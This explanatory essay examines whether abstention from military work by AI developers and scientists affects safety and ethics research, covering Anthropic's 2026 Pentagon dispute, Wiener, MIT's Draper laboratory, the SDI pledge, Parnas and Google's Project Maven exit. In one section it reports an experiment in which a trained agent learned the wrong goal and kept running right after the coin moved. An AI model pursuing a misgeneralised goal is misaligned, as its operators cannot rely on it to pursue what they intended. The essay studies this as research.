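# Whether AI Developers' Abstention from Military Work Affects Safety and Ethics Research

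## What counts as abstaining from military work, and how could it affect research?

Abstention from military work means a company, university or individual researcher declines to build or study technology for armed forces, or declines a defined part of that work. Scientists did this long before there were AI companies. Among AI developers, it has ranged from a robot maker that turns away all defence business to a model developer that supplied the US Department of Defense (also called the Pentagon and, by the current administration, the Department of War) but forbade two uses. Abstention changes what a military can buy. It may also change research on how to make AI systems safe and which uses of them are acceptable, and experts disagree about whether that effect is harmful.

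Ketra Schmitt, who edits a journal on technology and society, argued for taking part in defence research in *Ethical Defense Research?* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2025). If the researchers who could do this work stay away because they find it too divisive or too immoral, Schmitt asks, "Who is left in the room?" Schmitt argues that the profit motive in the arms business makes the presence of ethics researchers more urgent. The column also gives the counter-example of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener worked on anti-aircraft targeting during the Second World War and later cut all ties with military-funded projects, which by Schmitt's account damaged his career and reputation. Schmitt respects the choice but hopes that people with Wiener's mix of skills will stay. The argument rests on plausibility, as Schmitt offers no measurement of what happens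 when ethicists leave defence research.

### Forms of abstention

The broadest form covers military work of every kind. Figure's founder promised in *Roadmap to a positive future powered by AI* not to place the company's humanoid robots "in military or defense applications" or in any role that requires harming people. On a plain reading, the promise rules out robots that unload crates at an army depot as well as robots that carry guns.

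Other robot makers abstain only from weapons work. Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities* commits its signatories not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. It does not object to the technologies states already use to defend themselves, so a signatory could sell an unarmed inspection robot to an army without breaking the pledge. The letter also includes a small commitment to safety research, a promise to explore technical features that would make the signatories' robots harder to weaponise.

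A developer can also supply a military under contract or policy terms that forbid certain uses. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did this, though its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon makes it easy to mistake for a company that shuns military work. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the tasks Claude was already doing for the department and other security agencies. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance, which Amodei, its chief executive, called incompatible with democratic values. It also refused to allow fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, mainly on the grounds that today's models are not reliable enough. Amodei allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.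 The limit on weapons is therefore largely technical, and better engineering could remove it, whereas the limit on surveillance is an ethical judgment. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for anything the law permits. It threatened to pull the contract, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*.

Some researchers would study defence but not take defence money. Schmitt holds that this is possible but names nobody who does it. A near example is *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on military AI from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving paid for the paper, but nothing in it suggests that its authors or CNAS turn down defence money.

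Finally, an individual can abstain whatever their employer does. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, funded a postdoctoral year for the AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers. He studied how a robot might use its sensors to map its surroundings. Mackenzie's *A Focus on Trust* reports that Kuipers then realised his only likely sponsors wanted the technology for cruise missiles, and resolved never to accept military funding again. He applies the rule even to harmless projects. In an interview with Trinity News, a Dublin student newspaper, he granted that military agencies pay for some virtuous research, but he called his stance "a testimony" and said a testimony must be clear and visible to be useful.

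### The research at stake

Safety research is technical work to make AI systems reliable and understandable, and make them do what their operators intend. Ethics research is the study of which uses of AI are acceptable, who is responsible for harm, and how to put such judgments into practice.

Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with whether a model pursues the objectives its makers and operators intend. CNAS uses the word in this narrow sense and notes that others also use it to cover whether AI's effects on society are desirable. The Pentagon's digital and AI office defines alignment as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values in their behaviour and outputs. Because these definitions differ, people may disagree about whether a model is aligned or broken when it declines a lawful order due to its training or its developer's policy (called a refusal).

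A misaligned system differs from an unreliable one because it has learned the wrong goal. CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers trained a software agent to run through obstacle courses and collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, and nothing in training had separated that from the real goal. More capability usually fixes ordinary unreliability, but it will make a targeting system that has learned the wrong targets better at finding them.

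Two older practices are also relevant. Safety engineering aims to show that a critical system, such as an aircraft, nuclear plant or weapon, meets an agreed level of risk. One of its standard tools, the fault tree, starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Test and evaluation is the military's process for checking that a system works and is safe, before and after it enters service. It has been shaped by accidents. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. CNAS judges that the decades of testing work prompted by such incidents have served reasonably well for conventional software, whose rules an engineer can trace line by line. They serve less well for neural networks, whose behaviour depends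 on as many as trillions of learned numbers. CNAS adds that the technical talent for AI is mostly in the private sector. The military has long experience of certifying weapons, but private firms employ most of the people who know how models fail, so the firms' willingness to take part might matter for safety.

### What the US defence budget calls research

A lab can accept one kind of defence money and decline another, and in the United States the kinds have official codes. *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) defines them in full. The amounts below are the fiscal 2027 requests in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). Congress may change these amounts.

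| Code | Name | What the money pays for | Request, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Study of fundamental phenomena with no specific product or process in mind, in fields related to long-term security needs | $2.14 billion |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Study of how to meet a recognised need, up to showing that a solution is feasible, but short of developing a system | $6.09 billion |
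| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Components and prototypes for field experiments or tests in simulated settings | $17.44 billion |

Together the three make up what the Pentagon calls its science and technology budget. They come to about 7.5 per cent of a total request of $343.7 billion, and the balance among them is moving away from fundamental work. Compared with actual spending in fiscal 2025, the request for 6.1 is a fifth lower and the request for 6.3 is almost 80 per cent higher. Universities depend most on 6.1. They received $1.6 billion of the $2.8 billion in that category in fiscal 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

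Much of formal test and evaluation falls outside all three. Category 6.4 pays for testing prototypes in realistic operating conditions, 6.5 includes live-fire and initial operational tests, and 6.6 maintains the test ranges. A university group can rely on 6.1 funding for years without being involved in weapons trials, so giving up that money means losing the defence funding least connected to weapons. No category is labelled "safety" or "ethics", so budget totals cannot show how much research of either kind an abstainer forgoes.

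### Five routes from abstention to research

**Where methods are tested.** Safety methods need testing in the conditions where they will be used, and war involves some that civilian products seldom meet. CNAS lists friction, deception, rapid change and enemies who try to disrupt the system, and finds only limited research on whether military settings make models more prone to misaligned behaviour. If abstention did harm here, methods that had passed civilian trials would fail in military ones, and the military's testers would discover this late because the developers who understood the models were not involved. If abstention helped, immature systems would stay out of military service while developers fixed their faults in civilian settings, and the fixes would also work in military use. Joint work can also be missing because the military did not accept a developer's offer. Amodei wrote that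 Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on the reliability of autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

**Who funds the work.** This route is easier to follow because funding leaves records. If abstaining harmed research, safety or ethics projects would shrink or close after a lab gave up defence grants, and no other sponsor would replace the money. If it helped, new sponsors would arrive and topics would shift towards questions that a defence agency would not fund. Kuipers's career can support either reading. He supervised 37 doctoral students at two universities and turned to the ethics of AI late in his career. But he moved to other projects when the likely sponsors of his mapping research turned out to want missiles, and Mackenzie does not say what the mapping research lost.

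Abstention could affect research by changing who does it. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributes AI researchers' influence partly to scarcity. Employers compete for too few of them, so a threat to leave carries weight. In the harmful case, Schmitt's empty room, military projects would have trouble filling their testing posts, and the people who signed off evaluations would know less about how models fail. In the helpful case, an employer that abstains would find it easier to hire and keep safety researchers. There is some reason to expect a link between opposition to military work and support for AI safety. By Belfield's count, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, and more than 8,000 people had signed another letter that year calling for safe and beneficial AI. These totals don't show how many people signed both, or how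 replaceable a given person or firm is, meaning the extent to which someone else would do the work they refused.

**Who sets the terms of use.** Contract terms are one way to put ethics research into practice. An abstainer may leave military contracts to suppliers who accept any lawful use, in which case successive contracts would contain fewer limits. Or others may follow its example, and its limits would appear in rivals' contracts, in military directives or in law. Belfield records a case that points towards the second outcome. In April 2018, 50 signatories announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology over a centre it ran with the arms maker Hanwha Systems, and the institute soon stated that it would not work on autonomous weapons. The timing suggests that the boycott had an effect, but the institute may never have intended to do such work.

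**How independent and trusted researchers remain.** Schmitt thinks that ethicists who engage with defence agencies may steer them towards more reflection, but concedes that this hope is "perhaps naïve". Kuipers's testimony, by contrast, persuades only as long as he takes no military money. If abstention harmed research by reducing trust, officials would dismiss abstainers as uninformed and deny them the data they need. If it helped, researchers without defence money would publish more findings unwelcome to the military than comparable colleagues who had it, and the public and foreign governments would trust their evaluations more. CNAS warns that developers have conflicts of interest when they assess their own models. That warning applies to any supplier with a contract to protect, though a company can have such a conflict without any military customers.

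### The missing comparison

The effect of an abstention is the difference between the research that followed and the research that would have followed if the abstainer had taken part. Researchers can observe only the first, so every estimate relies on a substitute for the second, and the usual substitutes are poor.

Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project. If ethics research at Google and elsewhere grew afterwards, that growth would be weak evidence that the decision caused it, because the field was already growing fast. Belfield lists nine organisations concerned with AI's effects on society that were founded between the end of 2014 and the end of 2017.

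Comparing firms that abstain with firms that do not can also mislead, because the two groups differed beforehand. A company that plans to sell robots to warehouses and households gives up less by refusing defence work than one whose best customer is an air force, and it probably hires different people. Individual careers can mislead too. Kuipers had a long career after he gave up military money and Wiener suffered for doing so, but magazines seldom profile researchers who abstained and then dropped out of the field. Participants in military work may also do safety research that secrecy prevents them from publishing, so counting papers would understate their output.

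Researchers could make a better comparison if a university rule took effect on a fixed date and bound some laboratories but not similar ones elsewhere. They could then compare what each group published, and who paid for it, before and after the rule. Successive versions of a military contract would show whether a limit remained after the company that had asked for it left. Both methods would measure the effect on the abstainer, or on one contract, more reliably than the effect on the field, because money and people that leave one laboratory often move to another.

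## What followed when earlier scientists refused military work?

Three American cases in which scientists refused military work are old enough to show what followed. In 1947 a mathematician withheld a paper from a missile project. Between 1970 and 1973 a university gave up a missile-guidance laboratory, and in 1985 and 1986 thousands of academics pledged to take no money from a missile-defence programme. Because each is a single case, described largely by participants, it is easier to establish what came after a refusal than what the refusal caused.

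### Wiener's letter

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener wrote a paper for the National Defense Research Committee, which organised American scientists' work on weapons. An engineer on a guided-missile project, who worked for Boeing according to the historian Triclot, later asked him for a copy. Wiener refused in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947), which the Atlantic Monthly printed.

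Wiener argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, supplying scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent. He said the scientists who built the bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted with it, and that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain. He thought guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. But he also disliked secrecy, and warned that wartime restrictions on scientific exchange would end in the death of science if they continued in peacetime. He wanted scientists to share in deciding what to withhold, and wrote, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate."

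Wiener's letter kept almost nothing from Boeing because, as he pointed out, the paper belonged to the government and the engineer could request it there. He called this part of his refusal a "pro forma" protest. He made a more substantial commitment about future work, saying he did not expect to publish anything that militarists could use to do damage. In *Pure Science*, a column in the socialist paper Labor Action, Fenwick (1947) judged the refusal honourable but "of limited utility".

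Stever (*In War and Peace*, 2002) recalls that the Army Air Force cancelled half of its 28 missile programmes in 1947. President Truman cut defence spending from $44.7 billion in 1946 to $13.1 billion in 1947, which is enough to explain the cancellations, so their timing does not show that Wiener caused them.

Wiener soon conceded that he was replaceable. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, he wrote that scientists who tried to suppress the new field would leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. He thought the best they could do was explain the field to the public and limit their own work to subjects far from war, such as physiology and psychology. Abstention therefore redirected Wiener's own research, but no one appears to have measured how it affected work on missile control.

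There is little evidence that Norbert Wiener suffered for refusing military work. Schmitt's column in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine mentions no post or grant that Wiener lost, and he remained a professor at MIT. His influence on the ethics of computing is easier to see. The same magazine dedicated a special issue to him, and an article in it, *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*, credits him with raising the problem of military influence over science years before President Eisenhower did. By 1949 he was warning that automation could bring "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty", in an article that Markoff later brought to light in The New York Times. These tributes show that later ethicists read him, but not how much of his influence came from his refusal and how much from his fame as the founder of cybernetics.

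### MIT gives up a laboratory

Wiener's university later faced the same question about a whole laboratory. The Instrumentation Laboratory, which the engineer Charles Stark Draper founded in the 1930s, had designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon nuclear missiles. In December 1968, 50 senior faculty members signed what became the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968), which called the misuse of scientific knowledge a major threat to mankind. Students and faculty organised a one-day research stoppage on 4 March 1969.

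The students then turned to Poseidon. They argued that it would speed up the arms race because each missile could deliver several warheads. *Draper at 25*, the laboratory's own anniversary history (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), reports that in April the students demanded a moratorium on all weapons research at MIT, and that the university's president, Howard Johnson, refused. He appointed a panel to review the Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory, an electronics centre that worked mainly for the Air Force.

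The panel had 22 members, from laboratory staff to the linguist and anti-war campaigner Noam Chomsky, and it recommended keeping both laboratories. Forty years later, in the MIT oral history *William F. Pounds* (2009), its chairman explained that he got the members to agree on a conclusion by not asking them to agree on the reasons. Some thought the weapons work served the country. Others thought it evil but expected that, if MIT gave it up, somebody else would do it "under the cover of darkness" and with less supervision.

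MIT's governing board decided that the university should take on no new obligations to design or develop weapons for operational use, though it could still do research with defence applications. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that Johnson announced the contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance would not be renewed, and that he doubted MIT could find enough money to convert the laboratories to other work. Draper opposed the policy and retired as director. After a trial year, Johnson concluded that Lincoln could comply with the policy but the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after Draper, could not. MIT made the Draper laboratory a separate division in 1970 and an independent non-profit corporation on 1 July 1973.

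The weapons work moved with the laboratory when it left MIT. The laboratory did shrink at first. MIT's *Report of the President* (1972) put the laboratory's spending in 1970–71 at $46 million, about 8 per cent less than the year before, and its staff at 1,714, about 10 per cent fewer. But MIT also reported a general downturn in the laboratory's main fields and less money from NASA, so the new policy may explain little of the fall. In 1971, while the laboratory still belonged to MIT but had its own board, the Navy put it in charge of guidance for the next submarine missile, Trident I. The government later transferred every existing contract from MIT to the new corporation.

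Trident I entered service in 1979. The laboratory also designed guidance for the Air Force's MX missile and for Trident II, and Morgan and colleagues report that it grew through the 1970s and into the 1980s. It had just over 2,000 full-time employees in 1988 but only 1,104 by 1995, when the Cold War was over and Trident II was finished. The laboratory shrank because a weapons programme ended, after growing despite the loss of its university. Morgan and colleagues were writing an anniversary history and had reasons to present independence as a success, but the missile programmes are a matter of public record. Wiltshire's 1980 Harvard Crimson report, *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, also described nuclear guidance as dominating the laboratory's priorities.

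The critics were also right about supervision. During the trial year, an MIT committee reviewed the laboratory's proposals, and doubts about the new standard delayed the laboratory's bid for Trident I. That oversight ended when the laboratory became independent. Morgan and colleagues count easier decisions, "without the involvement of the Institute hierarchy", among the benefits of independence.

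MIT gave up control of Draper but kept most of its ties to the laboratory. Over the next 25 years, 725 MIT graduate students completed degrees while working at Draper, and in fiscal 1997 the laboratory paid for more than $2 million of research on university campuses. Pounds thought things had gone on "almost just the same". He said that losing a large contractor left the academic departments to cover more of MIT's overheads, but that the laboratories had never been profitable.

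The dispute does not seem to have harmed safety research. In the early 1970s the Draper laboratory adapted an Apollo computer to fly a former Navy F-8 jet for NASA. The pilot's controls had no mechanical link to the wings and tail, so a computer failure could bring the aircraft down. Draper's engineers developed systems in which several computers did the same task at once and voted on what to do, so that if one failed the others could continue. The F-8 first flew under digital control in May 1972, between the announcement of the separation and its completion, and the Space Shuttle later used the same approach. The laboratory did this safety work for a civilian agency while relying largely on weapons contracts for its funding. Nothing suggests that the protests slowed or helped the work.

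Lincoln Laboratory shows what MIT could influence by keeping a military laboratory. A standing committee met four times in 1970–71, mostly to review the laboratory's technical programmes. Over the same year, Lincoln's air traffic control group grew from 10 people to 28 and got about half its money from outside defence. Other staff worked on detecting air pollution and on computer guidance for medical aides. The committee may not have caused this civilian work, because Draper was also taking on medical and industrial projects, and both laboratories had good reason to look for civilian sponsors while federal money was tight.

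### The pledge against Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called Star Wars, was meant to detect, track and destroy attacking missiles, partly from space. In 1985 academics at the University of Illinois and Cornell University began a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as the American Physical Society quotes it. Signatories could still take other defence grants.

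The pledge spread quickly. By October 1985 it had reached more than 40 campuses, and most of the physics faculty at 12 of them had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut later counted nearly 7,000 signatures, including those of almost 60 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. Kogut helped organise the pledge, but an independent poll also suggests that many physicists shared the signatories' view. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had continued after the MIT dispute, hired a firm to interview 549 randomly chosen physicists, who opposed SDI by nearly two to one, according to Physics Today (1986).

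Scientists could have refused SDI money silently, as the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* notes, but the pledge's organisers also wanted Congress to hear them. They feared that taking part would lend their universities' names to the programme when it was seeking support. The pledge does not seem to have left SDI short of researchers. The programme's university office had received some 3,000 inquiries in 1985, and the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that supporters and opponents agreed the protests were unlikely to cripple the programme.

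Support for SDI in Congress weakened. Scribner's *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast* attributes this largely to sober technical studies by respected experts. The pledge may have helped to create an audience for those studies, but nobody can isolate how much it contributed. The pledge also drew an objection from a critic of the programme. Ruina's *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* expresses deep worry about SDI's goals but urges extreme caution about pressing colleagues to turn down its money. We do not know what the signatories studied instead of missile defence, so we cannot tell from the pledge whether refusing helped or harmed research on safety or ethics.

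### Parnas and the software that nobody could trust

One refusal from the same year did produce a technical argument. David Parnas, a software engineer, joined SDI's advisory panel on battle-management computing in May 1985 and resigned on 28 June. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) collects the eight short essays he sent with his resignation letter.

Parnas began with how engineers come to trust what they build. Most traditional engineering products behave continuously, meaning that a small change in input produces a small change in output, so engineers can calculate how a product will behave between the points they tested. Computer hardware does not behave continuously, but it consists largely of many copies of small circuits, and engineers can test one copy exhaustively. Software lacks both advantages because a tiny change in input can produce a completely different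 result, and it can be in far more states than anyone could test, with little repetition among them.

Programmers therefore rely on trial and error. They release a program when they are finding new mistakes slowly enough to satisfy managers, and its users find more. Parnas had seen the same thing happen with military software. Programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships to fix it, and trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

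Trial and error would not work for missile defence software. The programmers would have to write software to tell warheads from decoys without knowing what either looked like, and the enemy could change both on the day of battle. They could not predict which sensors, weapons and communication links would survive the opening attack. The software would have to meet strict deadlines under an unknown workload, and it would be larger than any yet attempted. Only a nuclear war could test it realistically, and the war would be over too quickly for anyone to correct a fault.

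He then considered the proposed remedies:

- **Better engineering methods** reduce errors without eliminating them. Parnas had been rebuilding a Navy program by the best academic methods since 1977. He had expected to need two to four years, and the project was still going. It had taught him that good design depends on experience with similar systems, and nobody had built one like this.
- **Artificial intelligence**, in the sense of rules of thumb copied from human experts, gave programs whose failures nobody could predict. For some of SDI's tasks there were no human experts to copy.
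- **Automatic programming** needs a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. The designers did not know enough about the attack to write one they could trust.
- **Mathematical proof** can show only that a program meets its specification, so it has the same gap. The proofs Parnas had seen also covered programs well under 500 lines long.

He concluded that nobody could ever believe "with any confidence" that the system would work. His point about size is out of date, because computers now check much longer proofs than they did in 1985, but his point about specifications does not depend on how powerful the tools are.

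The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported that some panel members thought he had judged too soon, since their job was to find problems and try to solve them. The panel, later known as the Eastport Study Group (1986), finished its work without him and concluded that the software was feasible. SAILDART's *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, raises another objection, that no law of computer science makes even the most complex program impossible to verify. That answers the claim that verification is impossible in principle, but it does not supply the missing specification.

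Parnas needed little from inside SDI to make this case. He told The New York Times (1985) that he reached his conclusions after the panel's first meeting, and most of his argument rests on features of missile defence that anyone could work out from its goals. *Statement on Star Wars* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985), written by Berkeley computer scientists who were not on the panel, also criticised the programme. But Parnas could not have gained his experience of military software without doing military work. He had spent more than eight years on programs for military aircraft, and he took his examples of the helicopters and the trucks from his military software experience.

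His seat on the panel let him report that none of its members had ever built battle-management software and that all of them stood to profit if the programme continued. It also made his departure news, because he was the first scientist known to have quit after SDI hired him. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reported that by December he was telling a committee of Congress that the software would be open to catastrophic failure.

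Parnas's critique drew on both inside knowledge and an outsider's freedom, but to gain that freedom he gave up only one panel, which paid $1,000 a day. He remained a consultant to the Navy and said that he had no objection to weapons development in general. His case supports independence from the particular programme under review, but it is poor support for total abstention, because someone who had always refused military work would have lacked much of his evidence.

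Ethics research benefited modestly. The computing journal that reprinted the essays did so in a forum on the risks computers pose to the public, and Bowyer (2002) later built a teaching module around the dispute for computing ethics students.

### Refusing without owning

In each case the government could continue without the person or institution that refused. It already had Wiener's paper. It transferred MIT's contracts to a new corporation, and the Navy could buy guidance systems directly from industry using drawings and specifications that Draper's engineers prepared. SDI's managers could fund other applicants. Refusal changed who did the work much more than whether it was done, and the large cuts followed changes in budgets and the end of the Cold War. Ethics benefited from the published reasons for refusing. If Wiener had ignored the engineer's request, or Parnas had resigned without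 writing his essays, later writers on computing would have had no account of their reasons to teach.

If a company alone holds the learned numbers that make up its model, an official cannot get a copy from a government archive, as Wiener's correspondent could. By refusing, the company can delay a military until the military finds or builds a substitute, which may take years, or weeks if a rival has a comparable model. The company can also supply the technology on conditions, as Anthropic did. MIT tried something similar when it allowed defence research but not operational weapons, and the arrangement failed because the laboratory could leave with its people, skills and contracts.

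A company's ownership of its AI model may also make criticism harder. Parnas could argue from the general nature of software and the declared aims of missile defence. But an engineer who doubts that a particular AI model is fit for a weapon needs to know how that model fails, and the developer holds much of that evidence. If the engineer resigns, the model and the test results stay with the company.

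## What changed after Google left Project Maven?

In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract after thousands of its employees objected. The earlier refusals had come from individual scientists, a university and a group of professors, whereas Google was a company with one of the world's largest AI research staffs. There are now eight years of evidence on what its managers, other researchers and the military did afterward.

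### The contract and the protest

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. The project applied computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to footage from surveillance aircraft and satellites, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*. Engineers train such software on frames in which human labellers have marked vehicles, buildings and people. The software then marks similar objects in new footage for an analyst to check.

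Drawing on Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that the first users of Maven's software, special operations troops in Somalia, found it so useless that they disconnected it. The software improved enough to pick out someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Officials said that Maven was meant only to lighten analysts' workload, but they also acknowledged that the ultimate goal was to help the military do its job better. Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019) pointed out that this sometimes means finding and killing people.

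Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 through a contractor, ECS Federal. The Intercept (2018) reported that executives played the contract down as worth only $9 million, but that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. The contract was part of a push to sell cloud services to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

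Journalists revealed the contract in March 2018. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest and a dozen resigned. The signatories wanted Google to cancel Maven and adopt an enforceable policy against ever building warfare technology. They also warned that the project would make it harder for Google to compete for talent, according to the extract in *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018).

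Academics followed in May with an open letter from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. It had more than 90 signatories on the day of its release, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and soon more than 700. The signatories asked Google to end the contract, not to develop military technology, to keep personal data out of military operations, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who helped write the letter, said in Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military* that she feared that Maven would make the US drone programme rely more on profiling and guilt by association, and that automation would make targeted killing less accountable.

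On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Google did not rule out other military AI contracts, so its decision fell well short of the total abstention the academics had demanded.

### Google's principles and reviews

Six days later Google published seven objectives for its AI work, which included following best practice in safety research. It also listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

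- technologies likely to cause overall harm, though where there was a material risk of harm Google could go ahead if the benefits substantially outweighed it
- weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people or directly help someone injure them
- surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

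Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It was therefore abstaining only from certain kinds of military work, and its rule could be read as either forbidding or allowing Maven. Software that labels objects in drone video is not itself a weapon, and whether it directly helps to injure people depends on what the military does with the labels.

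Google's announcement of its AI principles does not mention the protest. But in April staff had asked for a written policy, and Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the principles followed months of internal debate about Maven. No other change described here has such a direct and well-documented link to the protest.

To apply the principles, Google created a review process with three levels: a team that made first assessments, a group of senior specialists, and a council of executives for the hardest cases. By December 2018 it had completed more than 100 reviews. Ethical judgments changed what the company sold in two cases. In October 2018 it dropped out of bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and by December it had decided to hold back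 a general-purpose facial recognition service.

Google had less success with outside scrutiny. In March 2019 it announced an external advisory board, which ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI* described as a follow-up to the principles. Staff objected to one member, and Google dissolved the board within two weeks. The internal process lasted longer, and Google (2024) described a four-phase procedure, from research and design to governance and the sharing of results. But Google did not routinely publish individual decisions, so outside ethics researchers could learn little from how it had settled hard cases.

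The conflict with staff also continued after Google adopted the principles. In August 2018 employees learned of Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. In an email that Belfield quotes, two of them wrote that relying on staff to oppose one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

### A pledge, and the growth of research

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. About 2,400 people and 160 organisations signed at the launch, including Google's London AI laboratory, DeepMind, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis. The academics had asked Google for a promise in almost the same words two months earlier, which suggests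 a connection. But the international campaign against these weapons had begun in 2013, so the pledge might well have appeared without Maven.

Belfield concludes that activism by AI researchers changed corporate strategy and spurred the growth of research fields. Google's decisions are good evidence for the first claim, but the evidence for the second comes from other events. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to a research agenda for safe and beneficial AI, and more than a dozen groups published sets of AI principles after another conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. All the research groups Belfield lists existed before Google's part in Maven became public. Researchers built the field by holding conferences, writing agendas and founding institutes, and nothing in the study shows that refusing military work contributed. The study's examples are meant to illustrate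 activism rather than test its effects, and Belfield was an associate fellow of one of the centres listed.

Belfield was more guarded about military work, finding that activism had paused relations between the US military and technology firms, perhaps only temporarily. Belfield also warned that supporters of cooperation might prove more united than its opponents. According to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Google employees' leverage appeared limited by the time the company signed a new Pentagon AI contract in 2026.

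### Maven without Google

Maven could keep using Google's technology after Google left. The company's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until its contract ended in 2019. Kraus reports that another firm then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought the firm and ended its work on Maven.

Palantir, a data-analysis company, is often described as Google's replacement. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Palantir joined the project shortly after Google withdrew. Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, questions whether Palantir simply took over from Google. Public contract records show that Amazon and Microsoft received at least $50 million for work on Maven, and that Palantir had a $91.2 million contract from September 2020 to November 2022. Palantir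 had also begun work on a display for the project in 2018. Google was highly replaceable because so many other suppliers were available.

Palantir's display became the Maven Smart System. It combines intelligence from many sources on one map, and a user can select a target, compare the weapons available and order a strike from the same screen. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to pass possible targets to Ukrainian forces, as many as 267 in a day. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the main US targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000.

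By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 users, and the ceiling on Palantir's contract for it had passed $1 billion. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget.

This growth makes it unlikely that Google's exit held Maven back for long, but one member of the Maven team disagrees. In August 2021, a US drone strike carried out without Maven's help killed ten civilians in Kabul. He wrote that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. If he is right, abstention led to deaths by keeping a safety aid out of use. But he would need to show that Maven would have been analysing that drone's video if Google had stayed, and that it would have recognised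 the people as civilians. Kraus's account contains no evidence for either claim.

Suchman's worry about accountability has some support. One officer described agreeing with the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A human check this automatic may catch few errors, but outsiders have little way to measure how many it misses. Maven's budget is classified, and the Pentagon has exempted the project from freedom-of-information requests since soon after the Google controversy. The timing suggests that the controversy prompted the exemption but doesn't prove it. If so, the protest made it harder for independent researchers to study how Maven fails.

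### Did the protest cause the Pentagon's ethical principles?

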